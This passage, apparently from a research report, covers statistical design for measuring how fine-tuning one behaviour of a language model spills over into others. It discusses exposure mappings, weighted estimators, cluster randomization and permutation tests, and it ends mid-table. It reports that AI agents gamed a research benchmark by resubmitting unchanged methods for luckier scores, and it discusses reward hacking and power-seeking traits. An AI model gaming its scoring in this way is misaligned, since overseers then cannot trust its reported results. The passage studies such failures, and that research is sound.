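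Speck and Shepard paired their models as closely as possible. Each of their eight sets had one untouched model and three treated ones, which gave 24 treated runs, each matched to an untouched one. A hash of the parameters confirmed that the models in each set were bit-for-bit identical just before the treatment, so any later difference came from the replaced row.

Yet pairing made the main comparison barely more precise. The planned outcome was the loss barrier, which measures how much worse the model becomes partway along a straight line between the parameters of a treated model and its twin. For two of the treatments, the barriers had standard deviations of 0.0161 and 0.0236. The difference between them had a standard deviation of 0.0277, compared with the 0.0286 expected if the paired results were unrelated. More than 9,000 training steps had amplified a tiny initial difference until the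 shared seed no longer helped. Pairing might work better for a short fine-tune, which has less time to diverge, but a team should check the correlation in its pilot runs before relying on pairing.

### Comparisons with an untrained model in practice

Chen and colleagues used the untouched model as their control when their agents tried about 150 methods for each of ten alignment failures, on open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They scored each method by the share it achieved of the possible improvement over the untouched model, the same kind of scale that Domingues and colleagues used for bad behaviours. On a separate test of each failure, which the agents never saw, the leading method beat the untouched model in all ten cases. These estimates compare separate models, so spillover cannot bias them. They measure the effect of the fine-tune as run, including any drift.

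Choosing the best of many runs creates a different bias. If 150 equally good methods had scores with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best would score about 8 points above average by luck alone. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their comparison with methods proposed by human researchers, each of which they trained with three seeds. Some agents exploited the bias by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, which accounted for 26 of the 39 methods that Chen and colleagues flagged for cheating. Retraining the best method and reporting only the new result removes this bias. Chen and colleagues did something close to this when they applied the selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The gains persisted, which a lucky set of parameters in the small model could not explain.

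Their results also contain a likely case of spillover. They rejected any method that significantly reduced general abilities, including the ability to follow precise instructions. The winning methods all passed, yet instruction-following fell in all ten cases, and in five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop was within its margin of error, because the test had only 200 prompts and could not reliably detect falls smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Ten falls out of ten are unlikely to be due to chance, even though the cases share five starting models and so are not fully independent. Without neutral fine-tunes, we cannot tell whether the alignment methods caused the decline or any fine-tune of that size would have.

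### Cost and small proxy models

Small fine-tunes take little enough compute to replicate properly. In the subliminal learning study, about 1,094 rounds of data generation, fine-tuning and testing took 518 GPU-hours, or less than half a GPU-hour each. At that rate, ten treated and ten neutral runs would take about ten GPU-hours. Speck and Shepard's 32 pretraining runs took 9.8 hours each, or about 314 hours in total.

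Researchers usually don't repeat training runs for large models. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested methods that train a model to give consistent answers to related prompts. They used five seeds for models of 7 to 20 billion parameters but only one for 70-billion-parameter models. The two methods that most reliably reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) did so in only 80 percent of runs. A single run would therefore have had about a one in five chance of showing the wrong direction of effect, although the runs differed in starting model as well as seed.

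A team can instead run the full experiment on a smaller *proxy model* and assume that the result carries over. König and colleagues consider this sound on internal and statistical validity, since the team can include real controls and enough runs. The risk is to external validity, because experiments on small models alone cannot show whether an effect persists at full size. Chen and colleagues' results on larger models give some reason to expect that the intended effects of training carry over. Spillover may carry over less well. In Schreiber and Goldstein's insecure-code experiments, only very large models became clearly more misaligned with both seeds. A small proxy would probably have shown little spillover from that fine-tune, so the team would still need at least a few treated and neutral runs at full size.

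## Exposure mappings: describing how much training reached each behaviour

Comparing separate runs shows what one list of trained behaviours does. With eight behaviours there are 256 possible lists, and a team will run only a few of them. To learn anything about the rest, it has to assume that some lists affect a given behaviour in the same way. An *exposure mapping* is a rule that expresses this assumption by reducing each list to the few features that are assumed to matter for that behaviour, such as whether the team trained that behaviour and how many related ones it trained.

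Aronow and Samii write the mapping as

D_i = f(z, θ_i).

Here z is the list of treatments, θ_i holds the relevant traits of unit i, and D_i is the exposure that unit i receives. For behaviours, θ_i could record the family to which behaviour i belongs. The mapping is correctly specified if any two lists that give a behaviour the same exposure also give it the same score:

if f(z, θ_i) = f(z′, θ_i), then Y_i(z) = Y_i(z′).

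If the exposure is z_i alone, this is the familiar assumption of no interference. At the other extreme, a mapping could give every list its own exposure level. Such a mapping could not be wrong, but the team could not use any run to learn about a list it had not tried. Useful mappings lie between these extremes.

In the invented example, a *family mapping* could record whether the team trains behaviour i and the number, k, of the other three behaviours in its family that the team trains. Each behaviour then has 8 exposure levels instead of 256 possible lists.

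Karwa, Airoldi and Rubin (2026), in *Average versus expected causal effects under interference*, show that any mapping of this kind lets one write the score as

Y_i = α_i + β_i z_i + B_i(k) + z_i C_i(k),

where B_i and C_i are zero when k is zero. The term β_i is the effect of training the behaviour alone in its family, B_i(k) is the spillover from the other family members, and C_i(k) is the interaction between the two. The equation assumes nothing beyond the mapping, because it has eight unknowns for eight levels. If the effects simply add up, C_i is zero and five unknowns remain. If each additional family member also contributes the same amount, there are only three. A real score close to its ceiling would break the first simplification.

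### Estimating the effect of an exposure

Suppose the team makes many runs and flips a coin for each behaviour in each run to decide whether to train it. It records every score as a gain over the untouched model, and each behaviour in each run counts as one unit. Aronow and Samii's method then has four steps:

1. Choose two exposure levels to compare, for example "trained along with its whole family" and "held out with no trained family member".
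2. Calculate π_i(d), the probability that unit i receives level d, by adding up the probabilities of all the lists that produce it. With eight behaviours, a computer can go through all 256 lists. With many more, it can simulate the coin flips instead.
3. Estimate the average score at each level. Take the units that received the level, divide each score by its probability, add up the results and divide by the total number of units, n.
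4. Subtract one average from the other.

The third step is the *Horvitz–Thompson estimator*:

average at level d ≈ (1/n) Σ Y_i / π_i(d), summed over the units with D_i = d.

The table gives the probability and the average gain for each level of the family mapping. All the numbers are invented.

| Other trained family members | Probability (same for trained and held-out) | Average gain if held out | Average gain if trained |
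|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/16 | 3.8 | 24 |
| 1 | 3/16 | 6 | 26 |
| 2 | 3/16 | 8 | 28 |
| 3 | 1/16 | 10 | 30 |

The weights matter when units differ in their chances of receiving a given exposure level. In a simulation on friendship networks from 144 American school classes, Aronow and Samii treated a random tenth of the students and compared untreated students who had a treated friend with untreated students who had none. Students with many friends were more likely to have a treated one, and they also differed in the outcome, the number of after-school activities. The true effect was about half an activity. A plain difference in averages overstated it by 0.42 activities, while the weighted estimates showed no visible bias. The same problem arises with behaviours if families differ in size, because a behaviour in a large family is more likely to have a trained relative.

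Horvitz–Thompson estimates are correct on average but can be very noisy. Suppose the team makes 16 runs, which give 128 scores. On average, 8 of them will be at the level "trained along with its whole family". All four members of a family reach that level together, so these scores come in fours. If the coin flips select three whole families instead of the expected two, there are 12 such scores. With an average gain of 30, the estimate is then 12 × 30 × 16 / 128 = 45. If they select only one whole family, the estimate is 15.

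The *Hájek estimator* fixes this by dividing by the sum of the weights that actually occurred instead of by n:

average at level d ≈ Σ [Y_i / π_i(d)] / Σ [1 / π_i(d)], both summed over the units with D_i = d.

It gives 30 in both cases, but it has a small bias, which shrinks as the experiment grows. Neither estimator helps if the coin flips never select a whole family, which would happen in about 13 percent of such 16-run experiments.

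Aronow and Samii applied the method to a programme against conflict in American middle schools. Researchers chose 28 of 56 schools at random to host it, and within those schools they chose half of the eligible students at random to take part. The outcome was whether a student wore the programme's wristband, which almost no eligible student did in the other schools. The mapping had five levels, which correspond closely to the situations of a behaviour in a fine-tune:

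| Student's exposure | Rise in wristband wearing, in points | Counterpart in a fine-tune |
|---|---|---|
| School had no programme | baseline | Untouched model |
| School had the programme, but neither the student nor any friend took part | 6 | Held out, no family member trained |
| A friend took part, but the student did not | 15 | Held out, a family member trained |
| The student took part, but no friend did | 29 | Trained alone in its family |
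| The student and a friend took part | 31 | Trained with a family member |

The 6-point rise corresponds to drift plus any spillover from outside the family. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from −7 to 18 points, so the general atmosphere of the school may have had no effect. Having a friend in the programme had a much clearer effect, with an interval from 8 to 23 points.

### Exposure levels that rarely or never occur

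The method works only if every unit has a positive probability of each level being compared. If the probability is zero, the weight 1/π is undefined, and the missing score can't be recovered with any amount of data. Sävje (2021), in *Causal inference with misspecified exposure mappings*, distinguishes two ways this can happen.

Some exposures are impossible for certain units. A person who lives alone cannot have two vaccinated housemates, and the only behaviour in a family cannot have a trained relative. The only sensible remedy is to leave such units out of the average. Other exposures are possible, but the experiment never produces them. If the team always trains exactly two behaviours per family, only two of the eight levels occur, and no value of k occurs for both trained and held-out behaviours.

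Coin flips can produce every exposure level, but some levels are rare. In the school simulation, a student with 39 friends had a 0.00067 probability of being treated while no friend was, so that student's score would have carried a weight of about 1,500. In the invented example, a behaviour has a 1/16 chance of being held out with no trained family member. An average of half a behaviour per run is at that level, but because all four behaviours in a family reach it together, 88 percent of runs contain none.

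The problem grows quickly with the number of behaviours that affect one another. If a unit has d neighbours and each unit is treated with probability p, the probability that the unit is treated and none of its neighbours are is p(1 − p)^d. Karwa and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimator can avoid the loss of precision from such rare exposures, and that when coin flips assign treatment, the sample needed to compare exposures can grow exponentially with d. With coin flips and eight behaviours that all affect one another, each behaviour has seven neighbours and the probability is 1/256. With twenty behaviours it is less than one in a million.

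Effects that average over the other behaviours take much less data to estimate. A behaviour's own-training effect, for example, comes from comparing its gains when trained with its gains when held out, which uses every score. However, unless the effects are additive, the result depends on how often the team trains the other behaviours.

The team can also choose its lists deliberately. To estimate the effect of treating a unit while its neighbours stay untreated, Karwa and colleagues pick a random set of units, no two of which are neighbours, then toss a coin to decide whether to treat each one and leave all their neighbours untreated. When every behaviour is a neighbour of every other, the set contains just one behaviour, so each run trains one behaviour or none. The untouched model already provides the result for training none, so every run can train one, as in the spillover matrix from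 *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. For contrasts between whole families, flipping one coin per family would raise the probability of each extreme level from 1/16 to 1/2.

A team can copy a model before training it, whereas a school experiment cannot put the same pupils through the same year both with and without the programme. Coin flips almost never produce the list with everything trained or the list with nothing trained, but these two are the easiest to arrange on purpose. Comparing a copy trained on everything with the untouched model gives an estimate of the full effect without any mapping. A mapping is useful for the other 254 lists, for example when the team can get good data for only five behaviours and has to decide which five.

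### When the mapping is wrong

The family mapping is wrong in the invented example because it ignores drift and the other family. A behaviour gains 30 points on average when the team trains it and the rest of its family, and 3.8 points when the team trains none of them. The contrast is about 26.2 points, but the full effect is 31.

Spillover from the other family accounts for 2 of the missing 4.8 points, and drift accounts for the other 2.8. The full effect includes 2 points of spillover from the other family. The coin flips train two behaviours in that family on average, whatever happens in the first family, so both averages include 1 point of this spillover and the subtraction removes it. A behaviour with no trained family member still drifts in 15 runs out of 16, because in those runs the team has trained at least one behaviour in the other family.

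Using the untouched model as the baseline, like the schools without a programme, raises the estimate to 30. The estimate is still one point too low because the coin flips train only half of the other family on average. Adding the other family to the mapping would make the mapping correct, but a behaviour would then reach full exposure only when the team trains all eight behaviours, which happens on average once in 256 runs.

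Sävje argues that a wrong mapping can still be useful, because researchers have asked exposure mappings to do two separate jobs. One is to define an interesting effect, and the other is to assume that nothing outside the mapping matters. A study of vaccination can define the effect of vaccinated housemates without claiming that infection never passes between households. Sävje therefore defines the *expected exposure effect* of level a compared with level b as the average over units of

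E[Y_i | D_i = a] − E[Y_i | D_i = b],

where each expectation averages over all the lists that the experiment could have produced at that level. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator is unbiased for this effect however wrong the mapping is.

In that sense 26.2 is correct, but it is specific to this experiment, in which the team trained each behaviour with probability 1/2. The same contrast would be 26.9 with probability 1/4 and 26.0 with probability 3/4.

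An unbiased estimate may not converge as the sample grows. Sävje calls the gap between a unit's actual score and its expected score at its exposure level the *specification error*. Even if these errors are large, the estimate will approach the expected exposure effect in a large sample, provided that both the errors and the exposures are only weakly related across units. This condition fails when a factor the mapping omits affects every unit at once. In a large vaccine trial, for instance, the mapping might include only vaccinated neighbours, while everyone's risk also depends on whether the population reaches herd immunity.

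This condition is hard to believe within one fine-tuned model. If training tips the model into emergent misalignment, many behaviours shift together. Averaging over more training runs would reduce the effect of that shared shift, but measuring fifty more behaviours in the same model would not. Since one run cannot affect another, the team can also compute a separate Horvitz–Thompson estimate from each run and use the variation between runs to measure uncertainty. This avoids a weakness of Aronow and Samii's variance formula, which Sävje shows can understate uncertainty when the exposure mapping is wrong.

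Auerbach, Auerbach and Tabord-Meehan (2024), in *Exposure effects are not automatically useful for policymaking*, accept Sävje's mathematics but reject the advice. They imagine a police department that assigns extra officers to random city blocks. Crime falls on those blocks, but some of it may only have moved elsewhere. To learn whether an additional officer prevents crime, the department has to add up the direct effect and all the spillovers, so it needs to know which blocks affect which. If it gets the neighbours wrong, the estimated spillover is a weighted sum of the real ones, and its sign and size may be unrelated to the effect of the policy. Auerbach and colleagues add that a nonzero estimate is still evidence that some spillover exists, and that if all spillovers have the same sign, the estimate shows which sign it is.

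A change to the invented example shows how serious this can be. If each trained behaviour took 8 points from every behaviour in the other family instead of adding 0.5, training all eight would lower every score by 3 points (20 + 6 + 3 − 32). The family contrast would still be 26.2, because both of its averages contain the same loss.

A team can make a wrong prediction by adding up correct exposure effects. Under the original rules, if the team trained one behaviour per run, a behaviour would gain 23 points in its own run, 5 in each of the three runs that train a relative and 3.5 in each of the four runs that train the other family. Adding these up to predict the effect of training everything gives 23 + 15 + 14 = 52 points. The true effect is 31 points, and the sum is too high because it includes the 3 points of drift eight times instead of once.

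Sävje's definition is enough for a team that wants to describe the runs it has made. A team making a decision about a list that nobody has run needs a mapping close to the truth, as Auerbach and colleagues argue.

### Regressing scores on randomly chosen training

Coin-flip runs also allow an analysis that needs no families. For each measured behaviour i, the team fits the equation

gain_i = a_i + w_i1 z_1 + w_i2 z_2 + … + w_i8 z_8

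across all its runs. The coefficient w_ij estimates how much training behaviour j adds to behaviour i, averaged over whatever else the team trained. Instead of restricting which behaviours matter, the regression restricts how their effects combine.

In the invented example, the coefficients are almost exactly 20 for the behaviour itself, 2 for its relatives and 0.5 for the other family. The predicted gain from training all eight behaviours is 31.1 points, close to the true 31. The equation also predicts a gain of 2.9 points from training nothing, when the true gain is 0, because nearly every run includes drift and the regression includes it in the constant a_i. The team should take its baseline from the untouched model, not from the equation.

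Coin-flip runs are efficient. With the invented standard deviation of 3 points between runs, detecting a 2-point spillover by comparing two recipes takes 96 runs, 48 per recipe. About the same number of coin-flip runs would estimate, with similar precision, all 64 effects of training on each of the eight behaviours, both on itself and on the others. The team would have to correct for testing so many coefficients, since about three of the 64 would look significant at the 5 percent level by chance alone.

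Researchers who trace a model's predictions back to its training data use the same regression at the level of single examples. They train many models on random subsets of a dataset and regress the output for one test input on indicators of which examples each subset contained. Work on image classifiers in 2022 named the fitted equation a *datamodel*. Fitting one takes a great many training runs, so later methods such as TRAK approximate the coefficients using gradients from a few trained models. An alignment team has only a handful of behaviours to switch on and off, so it can do enough training runs to fit the coefficients directly.

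The coefficients apply only to the datasets that the team switched on and off, not to the behaviours in general, so a new set of examples against sycophancy could have different spillovers. The equation also has no interaction terms, so it will overstate the gain from using many datasets together if related behaviours approach their ceiling together.

### Predicting spillover before training

A team that cannot afford dozens of runs could take the pattern of spillover from elsewhere and estimate only its size. Karwa and colleagues describe weighted mappings of the form

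e_i = Σ w_ij z_j, summed over the other behaviours j,

where the team fixes each w_ij in advance. It then fits gain_i = α + β z_i + γ e_i to its runs, which leaves three unknowns if all behaviours share them. The coefficient γ converts the forecast into points, and a value near zero suggests that the forecast is useless. The weights might come from the overlap between gradients, on which the tangent-space theorem rests, or from one of the forecasts that Hunter and colleagues tested against their spillover matrices. The table gives rank correlations with the spillover from supervised fine-tuning.

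| Forecast of the spillover from trait A to trait B | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Same training on the other models | 0.71 |
| System prompt for A on the same model | 0.58 |
| Drift: average effect on B of training the other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning on A in the same model | 0.42 |
| Forecast by Claude Opus 5.5 | up to 0.35 |
| Neutral fine-tunes | 0.34 |
| Correlation between A and B in people | 0.32 |
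| The model's own forecast | 0.24 |
| Effect of training B on A | 0.18 |

The system prompt is the most practical method in this table because it requires no training. A team could prompt its model towards each behaviour in turn, measure all the others and have a full set of weights within a day. Placing eight example answers before the question works less reliably. This gave a correlation of 0.67 in the base model of Qwen3.5-9B but only 0.16 in the chat model, the kind that alignment teams usually fine-tune.

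Claude Opus 5.5 had the definitions, test questions and grading rules for every trait, but not the results. Its predictions were about as accurate with no theory as with the best theory Hunter and colleagues supplied. It predicted the direction of the change correctly 64 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the models predicting their own spillover. A language model's judgement that two behaviours are unrelated is therefore weak grounds for using one as a control for the other.

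The drift forecast is the same whichever trait the team trains, yet it does as well as the system prompts. A forecast can therefore reach a correlation of 0.58 without any information about which behaviour affects which, and that is the information an exposure mapping is meant to supply. Part of the 0.71 may also come from drift that the models share. Before judging a forecast as a source of weights, a team should subtract the drift from both the forecast and the measured spillover.

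Hunter and colleagues also looked for groups of traits that move together, which could serve as behaviour families. They found three, which account for about half of the variation and appeared in all three models. One group combines narcissism, power-seeking and sycophancy. In another, agreeableness and caring about the user move in the opposite direction to punitiveness. The third contains honesty, cooperation and rule-based ethics. A mapping based on these groups alone would miss important effects. For example, training on cooperation lowered agreeableness and caring about the user, which belong to a different group.

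### Learned mappings and tests of simple ones

If a team uses software to learn the mapping from its runs, mappings that fit almost equally well can give different estimates of the effect, as Cao (2026) shows in *Causal Inference under Interference with Learned Exposure Mappings*. When a factory cuts its emissions, the effect on health elsewhere depends on how the wind carries pollution, which researchers have to infer from measurements. Cao simulated this with a true spillover effect of 2.0 and fitted four models of how pollution spreads. The models all explained between 97.0 and 97.5 percent of the variation in pollution, but their estimates of the spillover effect were 1.78, 1.88, 2.00 and 2.27.

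The estimates varied more for an emission cut at a single source, where they ranged from 0.51 to 1.56, than for cuts across a whole region, where they ranged from 1.79 to 2.42. The simulation was simple, and nobody has repeated it with fine-tuned models. If the pattern holds for them, a learned mapping would predict the effect of training many behaviours more reliably than the effect of one added dataset on one held-out behaviour.

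*Learning and Testing Exposure Mappings of Interference using Graph Convolutional Autoencoder* (Huber, Kueck and Mattes, 2026) uses a learned mapping to check a simpler one. The method trains a neural network to predict each person's outcome while compressing the treatments and traits of that person's contacts into a single number. If the simple mapping captures all the interference, this number should not improve the prediction once the simple exposure is known. In simulations, the test never rejected a correct mapping. It rejected a mapping that recorded only whether a person had any treated contact of a certain kind, and ignored contacts of contacts, in 32 percent of simulations with 500 people and about 90 percent with 2,000.

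Huber and colleagues assume that the researcher knows who is in contact with whom, and they need hundreds of units. An alignment team has no such network and would need 63 runs to collect 500 scores on eight behaviours, and scores from the same run are not independent. But it can apply the same logic with an ordinary regression. In the invented example, the team would predict each gain from the family mapping and the number of trained behaviours in the other family. The true coefficient on that number is 0.5 points. With 96 runs, its standard error for a single behaviour would be about 0.3, so the test would often miss the effect. Pooling all eight behaviours would reduce the standard error to about 0.1 if their noise is independent, which would make the flaw in the mapping easy to detect.

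A team can also test a mapping on lists unlike the ones used to fit it. Accurate predictions for more coin-flip runs would be weak evidence, for the reason Cao's simulation illustrates. A run that trains every behaviour is a harder test. In the version of the example where the two families harm each other, the family mapping predicts that a behaviour trained with its whole family will gain 13 points. When the team trains all eight behaviours, every score falls by 3 points instead. Noise of 3 points between runs could not plausibly explain that 16-point error.

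## Randomizing families of behaviours instead of single ones

When a team randomizes each behaviour separately, it rarely trains or holds out a whole family, so most held-out behaviours are affected by training on others in their family. In *cluster randomization*, the researcher instead groups units that affect one another into clusters and randomly chooses which clusters to treat. Miguel and Kremer's deworming study did this with schools, and an alignment team could do it with behaviour families.

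### One family trained, one held out

Suppose the team in the invented example trains all four behaviours in the deference family and none in the fabrication family. The gains are:

- trained behaviours: 20 + 2 × 3 + 3 = 29
- held-out behaviours: 0.5 × 4 + 3 = 5

The team still trains four behaviours, as it did before, but the comparison within the run comes out differently.

| Invented design | Gain if trained | Gain if held out | Difference |
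|---|---|---|---|
| Two behaviours in each family | 26 | 8 | 18 |
| One whole family | 29 | 5 | 24 |

Contamination of the controls falls from 8 points to 5. Of those 5 points, 2 come from the other family and 3 come from drift, which no grouping can remove. The full effect is 31 points, so the new estimate is still 7 points too low. The contaminated controls account for 5 of these 7 points. The other 2 are the spillover that the deference family would receive if the team also trained the fabrication family.

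Clustering brings the estimate closer to the full effect but further from the own-training effect of 20 points, which it overstates by 4 points. Because the team always trains the members of a family together, it cannot tell how much of a behaviour's gain comes from its own data and how much comes from data for the rest of the family.

### Clusters in a network

Users of a social network don't come in ready-made groups as pupils in schools do. *Graph Cluster Randomization* (Ugander, Karrer and colleagues, 2013) starts from a graph that links each user to the people who affect that user. Software divides the graph into clusters, and the researcher tosses a coin for each cluster to decide whether its users get a new feature. The aim is to estimate the full effect of giving everyone the feature.

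A user has *full neighbourhood exposure* if the user and all d neighbours receive the feature. If each coin assigns the feature with probability p, the probability of full exposure is p^(d+1) with individual coins and p^s with cluster coins, where s is the number of clusters that contain the user or a neighbour. In the family mapping with p = 1/2, one coin per family therefore raises the probability from 1/16 to 1/2. If the team mistakenly split a family between two clusters, the probability would be only 1/4. If the other family also counts as neighbours, one coin per family raises the probability from 1/256 to 1/4.

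Clusters can also be too large. Ugander and colleagues work out an example in which people stand in a ring and each person responds only to the two people beside them. The effect is estimated by weighting each person by the inverse of the exposure probability. The variance of this estimate is proportional to 7.5 when each person gets a separate coin flip, 4.8 when clusters of three share a flip, and 7.4 when clusters of ten do. The best size in this example is three, which is one person plus two neighbours. Variance is higher with very small clusters because they split most neighbourhoods between clusters, and with very large ones because they leave few independent coin flips.

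According to Karwa and colleagues, cluster designs can estimate the full effect very well when each unit and its neighbours fall within a few clusters. Otherwise, the variance can still grow exponentially with the number of neighbours, as it does when each unit is randomized separately.

### When grouping reduces bias

Eckles, Karrer and Ugander (2014), in *Design and analysis of experiments in networks*, give conditions under which cluster coins never produce a more biased estimate of the full effect than individual coins. They assume that effects add up:

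expected score of behaviour i = a_i + Σ_j B_ij z_j.

Here B_ij is the number of points that training behaviour j adds to behaviour i, and B_ii is the effect of training i itself. No B_ij may be negative. Over many draws, the average difference between trained and held-out behaviours contains only some of these terms. The values below come from the invented example. They leave out its drift, which does not fit this equation because it appears once no matter how many behaviours the team trains.

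| Design | Terms in the average difference | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| One coin per behaviour | B_ii only | 20 |
| One coin per family | B_ij for every j in the same family as i | 26 |
| Full effect | all B_ij | 28 |

If the team flips a separate coin for each behaviour, the effects of training the other behaviours cancel out of the difference, leaving only the effect of training the behaviour itself. Flipping one coin per family means the team trains a behaviour's relatives exactly when it trains the behaviour, so the relatives' effects remain in the difference. Since none of these effects is negative, including more of them can only bring the estimate closer to the full effect.

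The proof assumes that an independent coin flip decides whether each cluster is trained. If the team instead always trains exactly one of two families, the held-out family gains 2 points from that training, but the trained family gains nothing from the held-out one, so the difference falls from 26 to 24. Eckles and colleagues show that clustering does not always reduce bias when the researcher fixes the group sizes in this way. If each of the team's two groups contained half of each family, training one group would reproduce the original design and its estimate of 18. Choosing four of the eight behaviours at random would do slightly better, with an average estimate of 18.9.

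The guarantee also depends on the signs of the spillovers. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2025) extends the proof to cases in which all the spillovers run against the direct effect, as they often do between competing sellers. Neither proof covers a mixture of helpful and harmful spillovers. Suppose each trained behaviour lowered every behaviour in the other family by 1.5 points instead of raising it by 0.5. Without drift, the full effect would be 20 + 6 − 6 = 20. Individual coins would give the correct estimate, but family coins would give 26, because their estimate includes the helpful spillover within families and omits the harmful spillover between them. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, training on cooperation raised some traits and lowered others, so an alignment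 team cannot assume that the guarantee holds.

Even where the guarantee holds, the benefit may be small. Eckles and colleagues simulated networks of 1,000 people and found that clustering helped most when people's friends were also friends with one another and influenced one another strongly, and less when friendships were random. Behaviours in one model all share parameters, so most of them may be connected to one another, with a few stronger connections, rather than divided into separate communities.

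### Field comparisons on two platforms

Holtz and colleagues measured the benefit directly on Airbnb by comparing two experimental designs. They divided about 2.6 million listings into clusters, then randomly put a quarter of the clusters in an experiment that assigned treatment to individual listings and the rest in one that assigned it to whole clusters. For six days in March 2019, treated listings in both experiments had higher guest fees than control listings.

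The higher fees appeared to reduce bookings by 0.345 per listing with individual assignment and by 0.277 with clustered assignment. Guests who see more expensive and cheaper listings side by side can switch to the cheaper ones, so higher fees seem to reduce bookings more than they would if every listing charged them. Holtz and colleagues attribute 19.8 percent of the individual-assignment estimate to this interference (95 percent confidence interval: about 11 to 29 percent). The true share is probably higher, because some guests also compare listings from different clusters.

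On Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, the bias was in the opposite direction. Min, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing*, tested changes that encouraged people to share videos. Shares rose by 7.8 percent under individual assignment and by 26.6 percent under clustered assignment. People who receive a video often send one back, so the effect is larger when friends get the changes together. Individual assignment missed most of the effect because it separated friends who send each other videos.

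Only 45 percent of shares on Kuaishou stayed inside a cluster. Min and colleagues report that 90 percent of the shares in their clustered experiment stayed within the treated or the control group, up from 50 percent with individual assignment, but this figure includes only shares between people in the experiment, which covered 2 percent of users. Because so many shares left their cluster, the 26.6 percent may still be too low as an estimate of what would happen if everyone got the changes.

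No published alignment study appears to have randomized whole families of behaviours. Evidence that randomizing by cluster works in practice comes from platforms with thousands of clusters, whereas an alignment team might have two or six.

### The loss of precision

Behaviours in the same family tend to rise and fall together, so four scores from one family carry less information than four scores from unrelated behaviours. The *design effect* measures the cost. It is the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an estimate, compared with assigning the same units individually:

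design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here m is the number of behaviours per family and ρ is the correlation between the gains of two behaviours in the same family, apart from the effects of the assignment. With m = 4 and a hypothetical ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5. The standard error is about 1.6 times as large as it would be if the team assigned behaviours individually, so 24 behaviours in six families give about as much precision as 10 assigned individually.

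When clusters are large, even a small correlation within them can substantially increase the standard error. On Airbnb, the clustered experiment had three times as many listings as the individual one, but its standard error was about the same (0.012 bookings, compared with 0.013). This implies a design effect of roughly 2.6. With an average of 328 listings per cluster, a within-cluster correlation of only about 0.005 would produce that effect.

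For the full effect, the reduction in bias can outweigh the increase in variance. Suppose that the gains of single behaviours have a standard deviation of s points for reasons unrelated to the assignment, and that ρ is again 0.5. The table gives each design's average squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance.

| Invented design | Bias | Variance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
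| Two behaviours in each family | −13 | 0.25 s² | 169 + 0.25 s² |
| One whole family | −7 | 1.25 s² | 49 + 1.25 s² |

The original design has low variance because each family supplies both trained and held-out behaviours, so differences between families cancel. The two designs have equal error when s² = 120, or s ≈ 11 points. Training one whole family gives the better estimate of the full effect when s is smaller, and the original design does when s is larger, although it consistently underestimates the effect.

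An alignment team can recover much of the lost precision by swapping which family is trained. It trains deference in one copy of the model and fabrication in another, then compares each family's gain when trained to its gain when held out. Any lasting difference between the families, such as one being easier to train, cancels out. The comparison still gives 24 in the invented example, because swapping does not correct for drift or spillover between families.

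Measurements from before the experiment can also reduce variance. Min and colleagues predicted each group's outcome from its earlier behaviour and analysed only the part they could not predict. This cut the variance by 94 percent for one measure of how many users returned. They had to train the prediction model on one part of the data and apply it to another, because using the same data for both gave false alarms 8.5 percent of the time instead of the intended 5. A team with a few families has too little data for an elaborate prediction model, but it can subtract each behaviour's score before training, or its average gain in earlier runs.

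### Testing with only a few families

With so few clusters, the usual formulas for standard errors are unreliable. A *permutation test* avoids them by using only the random draw itself. Suppose the team has six families and draws three at random to train in a single run. It then takes these steps:

1. Calculate the average gain of the three trained families minus that of the three held-out ones.
2. List every other set of three families that the draw could have picked. There are 20 sets in all, including the real one.
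3. Recalculate the difference for each set, as if the team had trained those three families, while leaving the gains unchanged.
4. Find the share of the 20 differences that are at least as large as the real one. This is the one-sided p-value.

If it made no difference which families the team trained, each family's gain would have been the same under every draw, and the real difference would be equally likely to have any rank among the 20. Drift adds the same amount to every family, so it doesn't invalidate this reasoning, but the test can't detect it either.

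Suppose the trained families gain 30, 28 and 27 points and the held-out ones gain 6, 5 and 4. The real draw gives the largest of the 20 differences, so the p-value is 1/20 = 0.05, the smallest possible in a one-sided test. In a two-sided test the smallest possible p-value is 0.10, because exchanging the trained and held-out families gives a difference of the same size with the opposite sign.

| Families | Trained | Possible draws | Smallest one-sided p-value |
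|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 3 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 4 | 70 | 0.014 |
| 12 | 6 | 924 | 0.001 |

Assigning the same 24 behaviours individually and training 12 of them would give about 2.7 million possible draws. But splitting families into smaller ones to get more draws would bring back the contamination that clustering is meant to reduce.

A better solution is to make a second run with a new random draw. Two runs with six families each have 20 × 20 = 400 possible pairs of draws, so the smallest p-value falls to 0.0025. The invented example with two families would reach 1/32, or 0.03, after five runs. Each draw has to be random, so a team that plans to swap its families should toss a coin to decide which one to train first in each pair of runs, and each pair then counts as one random draw instead of two.

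### Where families could come from

The invented families are convenient because their members affect one another four times as strongly as they affect outsiders, but real families of behaviours have to come from data. The best available candidates are the three groups of traits that Hunter and colleagues found by factor analysis. Psychologists use factor analysis to find dimensions of personality in questionnaires, by identifying a few hidden quantities that would explain why many measured scores rise and fall together.

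Hunter and colleagues left out five traits that describe style, taste or safety behaviour, such as certainty and compliance with harmful requests. Prompting or training had produced 73 to 89 versions of each of their three base models, and they treated each version like a person who had answered a questionnaire on the other 19 traits. They first subtracted each method's average shift, so that drift would not make every trait appear related. The table shows the three factors they found. A trait's *loading* is its correlation with the factor, so a loading of 0.9 means the factor accounts for about 81 percent of the trait's variation.

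| Factor | Traits and loadings |
|---|---|
| 1 | Narcissism 0.86, claiming superintelligence 0.85, risk affinity 0.83, power-seeking 0.81, sycophancy 0.73, claiming sentience 0.54, acquiring resources 0.51 |
| 2 | Agreeableness 0.88, caring about the user 0.83, punitiveness −0.68, caring about animals 0.59, virtue ethics 0.50, spitefulness −0.44, neuroticism −0.43 |
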